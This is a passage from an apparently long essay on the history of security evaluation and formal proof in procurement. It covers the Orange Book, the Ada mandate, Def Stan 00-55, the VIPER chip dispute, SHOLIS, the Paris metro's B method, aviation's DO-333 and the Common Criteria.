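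Vendors had better reason to complain in other disputes. The final Orange Book left out the draft's examples of real products, and the evaluators, who had not written the criteria, had to work out what phrases such as "named objects" covered. By the mid-1980s they were insisting on detailed design documents even for C2 and B1, where the criteria required very little. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the developers, which raised the cost of a rating and added little assurance. But many of these disputes were over C2 and B1, which account for 60 of the 76 evaluations, so reinterpretation of the criteria is a poor explanation for the shortage of products in the higher classes.

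Export controls applied only to systems that had a B3 or A1 rating, the top of the scale, or could have earned one. The government reviewed each foreign sale of these systems under the rules for munitions. Vendors submitted about 15 licence applications a year in the late 1980s, and the government granted all of them. About half were for sending technical data to the vendors' own foreign subsidiaries.

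That record understates the harm, because it leaves out the vendors who never built such a system. Major computer companies earned about half or more of their revenue abroad, and the National Academies' committee thought no vendor would expose a mainstream product to munitions licensing. Multinational customers might also reject a product at home if they could not use it in their foreign offices. Digital cited export controls as one reason it expected too few sales. Still, export controls probably shrank a market that was already small, since B2 systems were exempt and did hardly better. IBM gave its B2 system away, and by 1990 the vendor of Multics, which had earned a B2 rating in 1985, was planning to discontinue it.

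Waivers did more damage, because they weakened demand among the customers the government had written the criteria for. A waiver is official permission to buy a product that does not meet a procurement requirement. The interviewee who described SCOMP's sales, quoted by MacKenzie and Pottinger, also said that requests for proposals would imply strong security requirements, which would then be "waived, watered down".

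The National Academies' committee collected 30 requests for proposals from 1989, ten from military organisations and 20 from civilian agencies. Five had no security requirements. Only two of the ten military requests named an Orange Book class, but this is weak evidence of indifference, since Johnson's later manual told officials to copy a class's requirements without naming it. Stronger evidence is that only 13 of the 30 required access controls and only six required a log of security events, which every class from C2 upwards includes. The sample is small, but it fits what the vendors described.

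Officials sometimes dropped a requirement because nothing on the market met it, as an Air Force purchasing office did with a C2 requirement for personal computers. Vendors could also challenge a strict requirement on the grounds that it limited competition. Because there were too few secure products, buyers could not insist on them, and without that pressure vendors did not build them. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a related cycle in prices, in which a small market raised the cost of each unit and so drove away more buyers.

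Some buyers wanted assurance but would not wait or pay for a rating. The database company Sybase spent five years building a product to the B1 requirements and released it in February 1990, before the center had finished its criteria for databases. The Air Force adopted it anyway for a system that tracked military airlifts, and expected to use it for a year before any results came out.

The NSA did something similar with LOCK, a secure system whose development it funded. Smith, who worked on the project, reports that the security-critical part took 211,000 hours of labour, or about 105 years of work for one person. The team used LOCK to build a guard that passed email between classified and less classified networks, and expected the NSA to pay for an A1 evaluation. The NSA was not prepared to pay, so the evaluation was never completed, but the agency "gleefully adopted" the guard because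 it accepted the team's argument that the system was secure.

This was reasonable for the NSA, which had the expertise to judge the evidence itself. But vendors learned from it that even the agency in charge of the ratings would buy unrated products. If a buyer will accept an unrated product, a rating is worth only the extra that the buyer chooses to pay for it, and the committee found that vendors without rated products had not noticeably lost sales.

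The NSA got a better result when it backed a product with large orders. For its STU-III secure telephone, it involved vendors in the design. Five companies competed, and three developed products less than three years after the contract award. The price fell from over $10,000 a unit to about $2,000, and in 1990 the Pentagon bought several thousand, most of them to lend to its contractors. Vendors responded to a buyer who paid for volume, but nobody asked them for an A1 proof, and years of research had come first, so the case is not evidence that proof would have sold.

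### Why banks did not buy

The strategy relied on spillover demand, meaning purchases of assured products by banks and others who were not obliged to buy them. Banks had money and worried about security. But the classes from B1 upwards were designed mainly to prevent disclosure, and banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes, such as a false entry in an account. They also had no equivalent of the military's clearances and classifications, so rules like "no read up" had little to apply to.

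The National Academies' committee listed incidents that a company's security staff typically dealt with. In one, an employee with access to billing records lowered certain customers' bills for a fee. In another, an employee copied a backup tape of confidential personnel records and showed the records to friends. None of the people involved had exceeded their authority to read or change data, so a perfectly verified access rule would have allowed every action. The companies wanted detailed logs and better tools for spotting suspicious patterns.

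Commercial customers were content with a C2 product, which kept logs and let users control who could open their files. They did not think they faced attackers as capable as the military's, so they saw no need for the military's level of assurance. By 1990 Lipner could see that they did not need the rules restricting access by clearance and would not use them. The proof behind an A1 system covered those rules, so a company that bought one would have paid for a proof of a property it did not want.

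The best explanation for the lack of a commercial market seems to be that buyers such as banks had no use for "no write down", which would have been enough without the other causes. Even if the government had halved evaluation times and abolished export controls, a bank would still have had no reason to buy it. It is less clear whether banks would have paid for proof of a property they needed, such as the protection of accounts from alteration. The market never tested this because the Orange Book tied assurance to a particular set of features, so a vendor could not sell a high rating for a simple system that proved only that property.

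The clearance rules did not suit all military users either. They reportedly worked well enough at the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon. But the Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment applied Bell and LaPadula's model to email, and the resulting system was almost unusable. Networks were making email much more common just as demand for shared mainframes was falling.

### "C2 by '92"

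In July 1987 a government committee on information security ordered federal agencies and their contractors to install C2-level protection by 1992 on multi-user computers that held classified or sensitive information. The center promoted the order with the slogan "C2 by '92". C2 did not include clearance rules, so the government was asking for much less than its criteria had been written to encourage. Lipner suggests that the center's leaders were reacting to the shortage of rated products and had probably come to accept the limits of the clearance rules.

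The lower requirement, C2, produced many more evaluated products. The center completed 30 evaluations from 1984 to 1992 and 46 in the following six years, 28 of those in 1994 and 1995. Most vendors put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation, so almost any commercial system an agency could buy had been through one. Waivers mattered less once standard products met the requirement.

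"C2 by '92" succeeded because the government wanted features that other customers would accept in the same product. Vendors could spread the cost over all their sales and avoid making a separate military version that would fall behind the commercial one. But a C2 rating could mean little in practice. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that in 1996 the rating for Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a machine with no network connection and its floppy disk drives disabled. An agency that connected the machine to a network was using it outside the conditions of its rating.

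### Whether the criteria failed

Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to change how vendors built products, and that neither commercial nor government customers valued the changes the Orange Book required. He thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, because it drew researchers and vendors into unproductive work on clearance rules, formal models of those rules, and paperwork.

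Some veterans of the programme judge it more kindly. Faigin (*Musings on a Book of Orange*, 2013) argues that "C2 by '92" was one reason Microsoft gave Windows NT stronger security, which later versions of Windows inherited. A former participant who replied to Faigin agrees that the evaluations produced very few useful products, but considers the criteria a tremendous success by other measures. They gave the industry a common vocabulary, and engineers who had worked with the NSA's evaluators took what they had learned to other companies. The participant believes this improved product development almost everywhere.

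Lipner accepts part of this, since most major vendors sought C2 ratings and the features that C2 required are now common. Most commercial systems had no security features in 1980, according to the National Academies, but by 1990 a significant number let users control access to their files. The spread of shared computers and networks gave vendors other reasons to add these features, however, and Lipner leaves open whether they would have done so without the Orange Book. Evaluated products also fared no better than others when independent researchers began to publish security flaws in the late 1990s.

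Both sides can be right because they are measuring different things. The Orange Book probably helped spread security features, but it did not create lasting demand for assurance. Faigin, who defends much of its legacy, says "people don't pay for invisible assurance."

### The Ada requirement

The Pentagon had similar trouble with a requirement that was much easier to check. It had paid for the development of Ada, a programming language designed to make software more reliable, and in April 1987 it issued a directive requiring Ada for software it maintained. Contractors did not have to prove anything about a program, and officials could easily check whether it was written in Ada. The trouble with Ada suggests that slow, difficult proof was not the only reason the A1 market failed.

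The Pentagon's Ada requirement had mixed results. *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a National Research Council study, found that the requirement seemed to have helped with custom software with no commercial counterpart, such as the programs in weapons. Where there was a strong commercial market, it was often counterproductive because it kept the Pentagon from using products and tools that companies had built for other languages. Many commercial firms chose C or C++ even when their own technical comparison might have favoured Ada. The Council thought the main reason was probably the infrastructure around those languages, and the Pentagon's purchases were too small to support an equivalent for Ada.

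The requirement also had waivers. Aharonian, a critic of the policy who wrote on an internet forum, quoted a Pentagon memo that let contractors propose another language "where cost-effective" if they could show that it would cost less over the system's life. Aharonian objected that the Pentagon had not defined how to show this, and that almost no independent measurements of Ada's costs existed, so a contractor could justify a waiver with anecdotes. Aharonian was a partisan in a long dispute, but the criticism is fair given the memo's wording, because a purchasing rule with an exception for cost needs an agreed way to measure it.

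The National Research Council proposed narrowing the requirement. Its committee recommended that the Pentagon keep using and promoting Ada in warfighting systems, and warned that a plan to stop investing in the language by the end of 1997 would undermine any future requirement to use it. But on 29 April 1997 Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible for the Pentagon's computers, told officials in a memorandum, *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, to choose languages according to cost, risk and the needs of each system. Brown (1997), in *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo*, explained for the Pentagon that this removed both the requirement and the need to apply for waivers. The change also covered weapons, where the Pentagon was often the only customer and the requirement had worked best.

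## Proof required for warships, trains and aircraft, 1988 to 2011

The Pentagon had asked for proof mainly to protect secrets, whereas the demand in Europe came from buyers whose systems could kill people if they failed. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reports that in 1986 an advisory council to the UK Cabinet Office suggested that mathematical proof should eventually be mandatory for any computer system whose failure could cause more than ten deaths. The UK Ministry of Defence required proof in its contracts. The Paris transport operator RATP developed enough expertise to expect proof from its suppliers, and aviation regulators came to accept it in place of some tests.

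### The UK standard for safety-critical software

The ministry's rule was Defence Standard 00-55. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* traces it to work inside the ministry in the early 1980s. In April 1989 a minister told Parliament that consultation would settle how far formal methods would be mandatory (Hansard, 1989). The ministry released a controversial draft later that year and an interim version on 5 April 1991.

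Defence Standard 00-55 covered software whose failure could be catastrophic. Suppliers had to write a formal specification and a formal design, then give formal arguments that the design matched the specification and that the code matched the design. This went further than the Orange Book's A1 class, which let vendors show informally that the code matched the specification. The Ministry of Defence also kept the older safeguards, so suppliers had to pay for proof in addition to them. Its 1991 guidance, *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT2)/1(1991)*, has sections on testing, a separate verification team and an independent safety auditor, as well as one on formal arguments.

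Software companies objected that nobody could achieve this level of formality with existing technology. They had some grounds, since the American projects of the previous decade had mostly run late or stopped before proving the code. The interim standard pointed towards full proof for the most critical uses but, as MacKenzie notes, allowed exceptions. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, nevertheless described it as mandating formal methods across a large and influential part of British industry.

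### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

While the ministry was drafting the standard, its own research laboratory was promoting a product that seemed to show it was achievable. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had designed VIPER, a microprocessor for systems such as weapons and aircraft controls. A team of three led by John Cullyer wanted to prove that the chip's design matched its specification. They could not do this in one step, even for such a simple chip, so they described it at four levels:

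- Level A stated what each instruction should change.
- Level B added the steps that the chip goes through to carry out an instruction.
- Level C described the chip's main components and how each should behave.
- Level D described the logic gates, in enough detail to control the equipment used in manufacturing.

A complete proof needed three links, from A to B, from B to C and from C to D. At the end of 1986 the team wrote that it had used formal methods "to prove that gate-level realizations conform to this top-level specification", but it made clear in the same paper that part of the proof was unfinished.

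Avra Cohn at the University of Cambridge then tried to check the upper links by machine. Cullyer's pencil-and-paper proof of the first link had taken three weeks. Cohn's version, which spelled out every inference, took six person-months and more than a million steps. Cohn next tried to prove that level C matched level A, but stopped in May 1988 after a partial proof of over seven million steps. Finishing it would have required much more work and a better tool. For the last link, down to the gates, the laboratory had relied on simulation and case-by-case checks.

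By then companies were selling VIPER. Two electronics firms had agreed to make prototypes, and a small company called Charter Technologies had bought licences to sell the design tools. The trade press reported that mathematicians had proved the chip free of design faults. In April 1988 a minister said that critical defence equipment delivered from the early 1990s would probably use it, according to Hansard (1988).

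NASA commissioned an assessment of VIPER from Computational Logic, a Texas company that was developing its own verified processor. The reviewers, Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, accepted only Cohn's proof of the first link. They concluded that VIPER had been "intensively simulated and informally checked" but not formally verified. Cullyer apparently conceded this, since he had written "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of a draft.

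Charter sued the ministry in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this, and Charter went into liquidation before a court could hear the case. In May a minister told Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved", but that it had been "verified by the best methods available" and that nobody had found an error in its design (Hansard (1991)).

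The ministry's defence had some merit. Hardly any published mathematical proofs are fully formal, and some people thought Brock and Hunt's standard too strict. But a customer who reads "proved" on a data sheet will probably assume that the proof covers the chip itself, and this proof stopped two levels above the gates. Charter's contract could have prevented the argument by listing the three links and stating whether the evidence for each was a machine-checked proof, a proof on paper or a simulation. Autodin II had ended up in court over a similar omission more than a decade earlier.

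VIPER never had a large market, so the dispute probably did not lose it many customers. Customers did not want to give up familiar processors, even ones with known bugs, for a new chip that needed new software and was too slow for many uses. Government policy also prohibited the ministry from requiring its contractors to use VIPER. MacKenzie counts one defence project that had adopted it by the time of the lawsuit, and one civil use, in signals for Australian level crossings. The minister said in May 1991 that no safety-critical system under the ministry's control was using VIPER, which fits MacKenzie's count if the defence project had not yet entered service.

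### SHOLIS: the standard in practice

The contract for SHOLIS, a shipboard system that advises crews on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land, did require proof. The system compares sensor readings with the limits for each type of helicopter and operation, and sounds an alarm when conditions exceed them. King, Hammond and colleagues (2000), in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, believe it was the first project completed under the 1991 standard. Praxis Critical Systems, a British software company, wrote the software as a subcontractor, starting in 1993. The whole job took 19 person-years.

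Praxis began with over 4,000 statements of requirements in English and turned them into a specification of about 300 pages, written partly in Z, a notation based on set theory. Two engineers then wrote about 150 proofs about the Z text, mostly to establish the conditions under which an operation has a well-defined result. Suppose a specification limits a counter to 100 and includes an operation that adds one to it. An engineer who tries to prove that the operation always works can't do so when the counter is at 100, and discovers that the specification doesn't cover that case. Other proofs established that the system warns whenever the readings are outside the limits and does not warn when they are inside, since a false alarm could stop a helicopter from landing.

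The programmers wrote the code in SPARK, a subset of Ada without features such as pointers and recursion that make programs hard to analyse. They added comments stating what each critical procedure assumed and what it had to achieve. A tool turned these into about 9,000 small theorems. About 3,100 concerned the system's functions and safety, and the other 5,900 concerned run-time errors such as division by zero. Software proved 6,800 of the theorems automatically, and engineers dealt with nearly all of the rest using an interactive proof tool.

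Praxis recorded how many faults each activity found and how much effort it took. The table gives the percentages from *The Value of Verification* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 1999), an earlier paper on the project. The last column divides the share of faults by the share of effort for activities mainly intended to find faults.

| Activity | Faults found (%) | Effort (%) | Faults ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|
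| Writing the specification | 3.5 | 5 | |
| Proofs about the specification | 16 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| High-level design | 1.5 | 2 | |
| Detailed design, coding and informal tests | 26.5 | 17.5 | |
| Unit tests | 16 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Integration tests | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.5 | 4 | 1.4 |
| System validation tests | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Acceptance tests | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Management, training and other work | 8 | 32 | |

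Proofs about the specification found as many faults as unit tests, which check individual pieces of the program, for a tenth of the effort. All the proof work took about 6.5% of the total effort, or a little over one person-year. Praxis would have written the Z specification anyway, so this is a fair measure of how much work the proofs added. It is also far less than one would have expected from American experience in the early 1980s, when specialists verified two to six lines a day. The code proofs for SHOLIS took roughly 190 working days for about 14,000 lines of Ada statements, or more than 70 lines a day. Much of the gain came because Praxis proved full correctness only for the most critical parts and checked the rest for run-time errors.

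The comparison with testing favours whichever method was used first, because early checks find the easy faults. King and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had not analysed how serious the faults were. They do report one comparison that largely avoids this problem. While the engineers were proving properties of the Z specification, an independent team wrote test cases from the same document with a similar amount of effort. Both groups started after the specification had passed formal reviews. The engineers found 50 faults in it and the test team found four. Some of the 50 came to light because the engineers had to understand exactly what each line meant, not because a proof failed.

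The case for the code proofs is weaker. They came after much of the testing and mostly found errors that would occur only in unlikely circumstances. One exception was a sequence of operations that broke a safety rule. A developer reproduced it by pressing a few buttons on the test installation. Unit tests found faults in two critical calculations that the proof tools could not have found, because the tools could not reason precisely about rounding. But the team checked a sample of other faults from unit testing and confirmed that the code proofs would have exposed them too.

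The proofs also left gaps. The team had no formal description of the device drivers. A full statement of what the scheduler had to achieve would have run to thousands of lines, so the engineers proved only selected properties of the scheduler. They also had to trust the compiler, and they switched off its optimiser after finding a bug there. King and colleagues attribute part of the success to the simple architecture, a single program on one processor, and doubt that they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system.

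King and colleagues report that the ministry, which paid for the proofs, reviewed none of them. An independent team inside Praxis checked a sample of the Z proofs and found only typographical errors. It also reviewed the code proofs, which anyone with the SPARK tools could rerun. SHOLIS is therefore good evidence that a skilled supplier can deliver useful proof under contract, though it does little to show that the ministry could have told a good proof from a bad one.

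### From required proof to a required argument

The Ministry of Defence revised the standard on 1 August 1997. The title of the revised *Def Stan 00-55* (1997) referred to "safety related" software instead of "safety critical" software. The ministry's accompanying guidance, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), had a section on the software safety case, which the 1991 guidance lacked. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

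In December 2004 a new issue of a companion standard, 00-56, replaced 00-55 and made the safety case central. Such a standard is called goal-based because the buyer states what the supplier must show and lets the supplier choose the evidence. Suppliers could still offer proof, but they could also offer test results, a record of past use or compliance with a civil standard. The change addressed the complaint that companies had made in 1989. It also suited a ministry that wanted to buy commercial products, whose developers had not followed a British military standard and were unlikely to do so in future. Neither point shows that the ministry had judged proof a failure, and its experience with SHOLIS would not have supported that judgement.

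The goal-based standard, 00-56, was hard to use. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), the ministry had expected it to provide guidance on developing and buying safety-related software, but this guidance "proved elusive" despite several attempts. The obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most downloaded defence standards. The ministry decided to reissue 00-55 because it needed clarity and consistency in its purchasing.

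A goal-based rule is harder for the buyer's staff to apply than a prescriptive one, because they must judge whether an unfamiliar argument is good enough instead of checking that the supplier used a named method. It also gives suppliers less reason to invest in proof. From 2004, a company that had trained engineers in Z and SPARK to qualify for defence work after 1991 had to compete with companies that could offer cheaper evidence.

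### RATP and the driverless metro

In the 1980s RATP, which runs the Paris metro, wanted to run trains closer together on the busy RER A line, using software to keep them apart. Its engineers were not satisfied that tests alone could show the software was safe, so they had parts of it checked by proof after the programmers had written it. The system entered service in 1989. The engineers then supported the development of the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial had devised, so that proof could guide the programming on the next project.

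That project was line 14, a driverless line that opened in October 1998. Matra Transport supplied the control system and developed its safety-critical software in B. A developer using B starts with an abstract description of the system, which consists of variables, an invariant (a condition that must always hold) and the operations that may change the variables. In a much simplified metro, one variable could be the set of track sections with a train on them and another the set of sections that a second train may enter. The invariant would be that no section belongs to both sets.

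The developer must first prove that every operation preserves the invariant. If *I* is the invariant, *P* the condition under which the operation may run and *S* the operation itself, the theorem is

(I ∧ P) ⇒ [S] I

where [S] I means that *I* holds after *S* has run. In the example, the operation that lets a train enter a section has as its condition that the section is empty, and without that condition the proof would fail. Bell and LaPadula had used the same reasoning for military secrets.

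The developer then replaces the abstract description with more concrete ones, a process called refinement. The set of occupied sections might become a list with one true-or-false entry per section. A second invariant links the two versions by requiring an entry to be true exactly when its section is in the set. For each operation, the developer proves that the concrete version produces only results that the abstract one allows. After enough steps, the description uses only ordinary programming constructs, and a translator turns it into Ada. The chain of proof therefore runs from the specification almost to the code. Boyer and Moore had complained that A1 lacked such a chain. The translator and the compiler must still be trusted. Line 14 used specially coded computation to detect errors while the program was running.

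Abrial reports that the software for line 14 had about 115,000 lines of B, 86,000 lines of Ada produced from them and 27,800 proofs. Software found about 92% of the proofs. The other 2,250 or so took people about seven months of work in total, or about 15 proofs per working day. The developers reported that neither later testing nor operation revealed a fault in the proved software. They also left out unit tests for this part of the system, so the proofs replaced some of the testing work.

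The absence of faults is impressive, but the people who reported it had an interest in the method, and their claim covers only whether the code matched the specification. RATP was unusually well placed to catch mistakes in the specification, because its own engineers knew the railway, understood B and ran a laboratory that checked suppliers' software independently.

Matra's railway business became part of Siemens, which used B again for the automatic shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport. That system was larger, with about 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,600 proofs, but people had to work on only about 3% of the proofs, compared with 8% on line 14. Siemens also used the method for metro systems in other cities, including New York and Barcelona, and its competitor Alstom adopted B for some of its products. The suppliers had already paid to train their engineers and build libraries of reusable proof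 rules, so the next proof cost less. This is the clearest case so far of one buyer's demand producing a method that suppliers kept using for others, although the other buyers were also railways with nearly the same hazards to rule out.

RATP failed to get every supplier to use B. Its engineers later developed a way to translate software written by other methods into a formal model, and did the safety proofs on that model themselves. RATP could then keep requiring proof while suppliers competed on methods, but only because it was willing to do some of the proving.

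### Aviation lets proof replace tests

Aircraft makers cannot sell an airliner until a regulator certifies it, and showing that its software is safe takes a great deal of testing. They usually satisfy regulators by following an industry standard called DO-178. The version from the early 1990s, DO-178B, did not require formal methods but allowed them as an alternative for some checks. Carreno (1993) explained this in *UK interim defence procurement standard 00-55*, a message to a mailing list that was discussing the British rule. The next version, DO-178C, appeared in December 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333.

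The standard grades software by the worst consequence of a failure. At level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. Suppose the software permits reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels on the ground, and one with only the lever pulled. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, out of 1,024 possible combinations. Developers have to write these tests, trace them to requirements and run them again when the software changes.

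DO-333 lets a developer use a proof for some of this work. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not, and the developer must justify every assumption. If the proof is about the source code, the developer must also show that the property survives compilation. Proof can then replace tests of individual functions if the developer shows by other means that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof about a program does not rule out a faulty connection or a wrong assumption about the processor.

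This changes the seller's arithmetic. If proof also saves *T* in testing on the first version and *u* on each later release, the break-even condition becomes

n × m + T + k × u ≥ F + k × c

When the savings on the left exceed the costs on the right, proof saves money even if customers won't pay more for it. SHOLIS gives a rough idea of the amounts. Unit tests took 25% of the effort and code proofs took 4%, so replacing about a sixth of the unit tests would have offset the effort spent on code proofs. Praxis didn't get this saving because it did both.

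Airbus had begun to replace some tests with proofs before DO-333 existed. For part of the software on the A380, which first flew in 2005, it used a tool called Caveat to prove that individual C functions met their specifications, and dropped the corresponding unit tests. Its engineers reported that the proofs cost less than the tests. The approach worked best on small functions with simple structure, and Airbus kept testing the rest in the usual way. It also used a tool called Astrée, which in 2003 showed that about 132,000 lines of flight-control code for the A340 were free of run-time errors. Airbus both developed the software and saved the money, so although it had to persuade the regulator, it didn't have to persuade a customer to value a property the customer couldn't see.

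Persuading an official to accept a proof in place of tests can be difficult, because tests are familiar and the official takes some responsibility for the change. *Proof VS Testing in the Context of Safety Standards*, by Galloway and Paige, offered a template for arguing that a particular proof tool can safely replace testing. DO-333 did something similar for a whole industry, since a company that meets its conditions doesn't have to argue again for each aircraft that proof can replace testing.

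### Why some of these demands lasted

Proof was feasible in all these cases because the systems were small and stable. VIPER was also small but hardly sold, so a system being small enough for a supplier to prove does not ensure that anyone will pay for the proof.

Competent judgement mattered more, although the buyer did not have to provide it. RATP had its own experts, Airbus answered to a regulator, and Praxis had a separate team to check its work. VIPER also had capable reviewers, but Brock and Hunt reported after the ministry had licensed the technology and Charter had begun to sell it. An independent review before the sale would have left Charter with more modest claims to advertise, and might have prevented the lawsuit.

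These cases differ most in what the customer or supplier could avoid. The ministry could not require VIPER, so potential users stayed with the processors they knew. It could require proof under 00-55, but the rule allowed exceptions, and after about 13 years suppliers could again choose their evidence. Under DO-178C, an aircraft maker can avoid proof but must still show that its software meets the regulator's objectives, which is expensive enough to make proof attractive. RATP's suppliers faced a similar obligation, since a driverless train cannot carry passengers until someone has approved its software.

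A1 offered vendors no such exchange, because it added proof without removing any tests.

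## Common Criteria and the separate market for smart cards, 1999 to 2026

The Orange Book had tied assurance to a fixed set of military features. In 1990, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published criteria that graded a product's assurance separately from its features. The maker of a small device with a single security function could then aim for the highest grade, because it had only that function to prove. Faigin agrees in *Musings on a Book of Orange* that tying assurance to features was a failure. Rules based on clearances need high assurance, but a product with no use for clearances can need it too.

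Lipner notes that a vendor selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations because each side had its own criteria. In 1999 governments replaced both sets with the Common Criteria, an international standard that kept the European separation.

Under the Common Criteria, a vendor writes a security target, which lists its claims about the product's security and states which parts of the product the evaluation covers. The vendor can write its own claims or adopt a protection profile, a standard list of requirements for one kind of product, such as a firewall or a passport chip. The vendor pays an accredited laboratory to examine the product against the target. A government body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

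Each evaluation also has an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), from EAL1 to EAL7. The descriptions in the table come from *Information Assurance* (2006), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The counts cover 186 products that the US scheme had validated, according to Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007).

| Level | What the evaluation examines | US products, 2007 |
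|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionality | 5 |
| EAL2 | Structure | 90 |
| EAL3 | Methodology | 33 |
| EAL4 | Methodology and design | 53 |
| EAL5 | Semiformal design | 3 |
| EAL6 | Semiformal verified design | 0 |
| EAL7 | Formal design | 2 |

Only the highest levels require vendors to use formal methods. At EAL6 they must supply a mathematical model of the security rules and prove that the modelled system cannot reach an insecure state, much as Bell and LaPadula did. EAL7 adds a formal specification of the design. Neither level requires a proof about the code, and the Orange Book's A1 class did not either. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Route Fifty that a buyer could therefore have confidence in the specification but not in the implementation. Of the 186 products, 181 had gone no higher than EAL4 and so had not needed formal methods.

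### NSTISSP 11 and the cost of evaluation

In January 2000 the US government adopted a policy called NSTISSP 11 for national security systems, which include those that hold classified information or control weapons. From 1 July 2002, agencies buying commercial security products for these systems had to choose ones that had passed a Common Criteria evaluation or the government's tests for cryptographic modules, known as FIPS 140. The policy exempted earlier purchases and let officials defer compliance, case by case, when the evaluated products did not meet a need or lacked the latest technology.

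The policy increased the supply of evaluated products. GAO counted about 20 in the US scheme in January 2002 and 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. Ten agencies had also bought evaluated products for systems the policy did not cover, so it created some demand beyond its requirements, at least inside the government. But an agency could comply by buying a product evaluated at a low level, so the policy gave vendors no reason to attempt a proof.

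GAO collected costs and durations from laboratories for EAL2 to EAL4, and charted them on scales that ended at $350,000 and 25 months. Lecture notes from the University of Texas, UT Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, give a range for each of two levels:

- An EAL2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months.
- An EAL4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years.

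In *Common Criteria*, Schaffer, an advocate of the scheme, quotes the same EAL2 figures from the laboratories to rebut complaints about cost, so they are unlikely to be exaggerated. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) cites studies that put a typical evaluation at $250,000 and two years.

Vendors and laboratories disagreed about how long the process took partly because they measured different periods. Laboratories counted from signing the contract to the end of testing, while vendors counted from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it. The vendors' count included an average of about six months spent writing the required documents.

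The main problem for buyers was that evaluated products were out of date. Of 18 agencies that had bought them, ten told GAO they had had difficulties. All ten said the listed products were not the current versions, and seven said the list lacked products they needed.

### Why general software stopped at EAL4

Countries in the Common Criteria arrangement accepted one another's certificates only up to EAL4. A vendor that sought a higher level might have to repeat the evaluation abroad, and in the United States the NSA itself had to test anything above EAL4. The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level at which adapting an existing product line is likely to be economical. Microsoft, Sun and Red Hat all had their operating systems certified at about this level.

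For a large vendor, producing a formal model was a bigger obstacle than the laboratory's fee. If a company sold 50 million copies of an operating system, even a $10 million evaluation would add only 20 cents to the cost of each copy. But modeling a product with tens of millions of lines of code would have been an enormous task, and the vendor would have had to revise the model for every release. In the break-even condition, *F* and *c* would both have been very large, while the extra margin *m* was close to zero because agencies already accepted EAL4.

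### Why certified products were still easy to attack

In the late 1990s, evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. When GAO asked whether the Common Criteria had improved this, officials had no data. Laboratories' nondisclosure agreements with vendors made it difficult for the government to collect data on the flaws they found. Officials did say that nearly every evaluation exposed flaws and led to two or three fixes on average. A vendor could also exclude a flawed feature from the evaluation and still sell the product with that feature.

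Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Route Fifty, "You are not testing the product at all. You are testing the paperwork." He was exaggerating, because even EAL1 includes independent tests, but those tests can miss a good deal. In *SoK*, Patel (2026) draws on experience as an evaluator at one US laboratory from 2019 to 2021 to explain how a product can pass evaluation and still be vulnerable.

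One cause is the narrow scope of a certificate. A vendor can exclude the features that customers use most from the evaluation, or assign a function such as checking passwords to another system and assume that system works. The certificate also applies only to the configuration that the laboratory tested. Vendors often describe that configuration in a separate manual that administrators never read, so an organisation can run a certified product for years in a configuration that nobody evaluated.

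Evaluators also have limited time and may assume a weak attacker. For most US evaluations, they search public sources for known flaws, then test whether someone with standard equipment and public knowledge could exploit them. Patel gives the example of a certified card PIN entry device that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire.

Security patches create another problem because a certificate covers only one version of a product. Customers must choose between installing a patch, which takes them off the certified version, and keeping a known flaw. Vendors can apply to extend a certificate to a minor update, but attackers can exploit the flaw before the extension is approved. Patel expects the problem to be worse for cloud services and products with AI components, which may change so often that there is no stable version to certify.

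Letting vendors choose their laboratory may also weaken scrutiny. Shapiro said that vendors were turning to a second evaluator when the first would not give them what they wanted. Schaffer reported that every product evaluated up to that point had passed. Buyers could therefore learn little from a certificate about how products compared. The pass record doesn't prove that laboratories were lenient, since vendors can fix or withdraw a product before the final decision.

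### The US abandons broad evaluation

In March 2014 the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme under the NSA, announced that broad evaluation of general-purpose operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost. Lipner calls this a further reversal of the direction set by the Orange Book, which had centered on such evaluations. Common Criteria members had already concluded that detailed examinations requiring extensive design documents had no benefit.

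NIAP replaced these examinations with narrow tests of specified features. Its *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2015) set out the new requirements. The US scheme has since dropped the seven levels and evaluates every product in a category against the same profile, "no more and no less", in Patel's words. Oracle certified version 7 of its Linux system against a later edition of the profile and at EAL1, though an earlier version had reached EAL4.

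NIAP's decision was reasonable, since vendors often wrote the design documents only after finishing the product. It is weak evidence about the value of proof, because no mainstream operating system had reached the levels that required proof. But it made proof harder to sell, because a vendor that proves its product correct now gets the same US certificate as a competitor that passes the standard tests.

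### The market for certified smart cards

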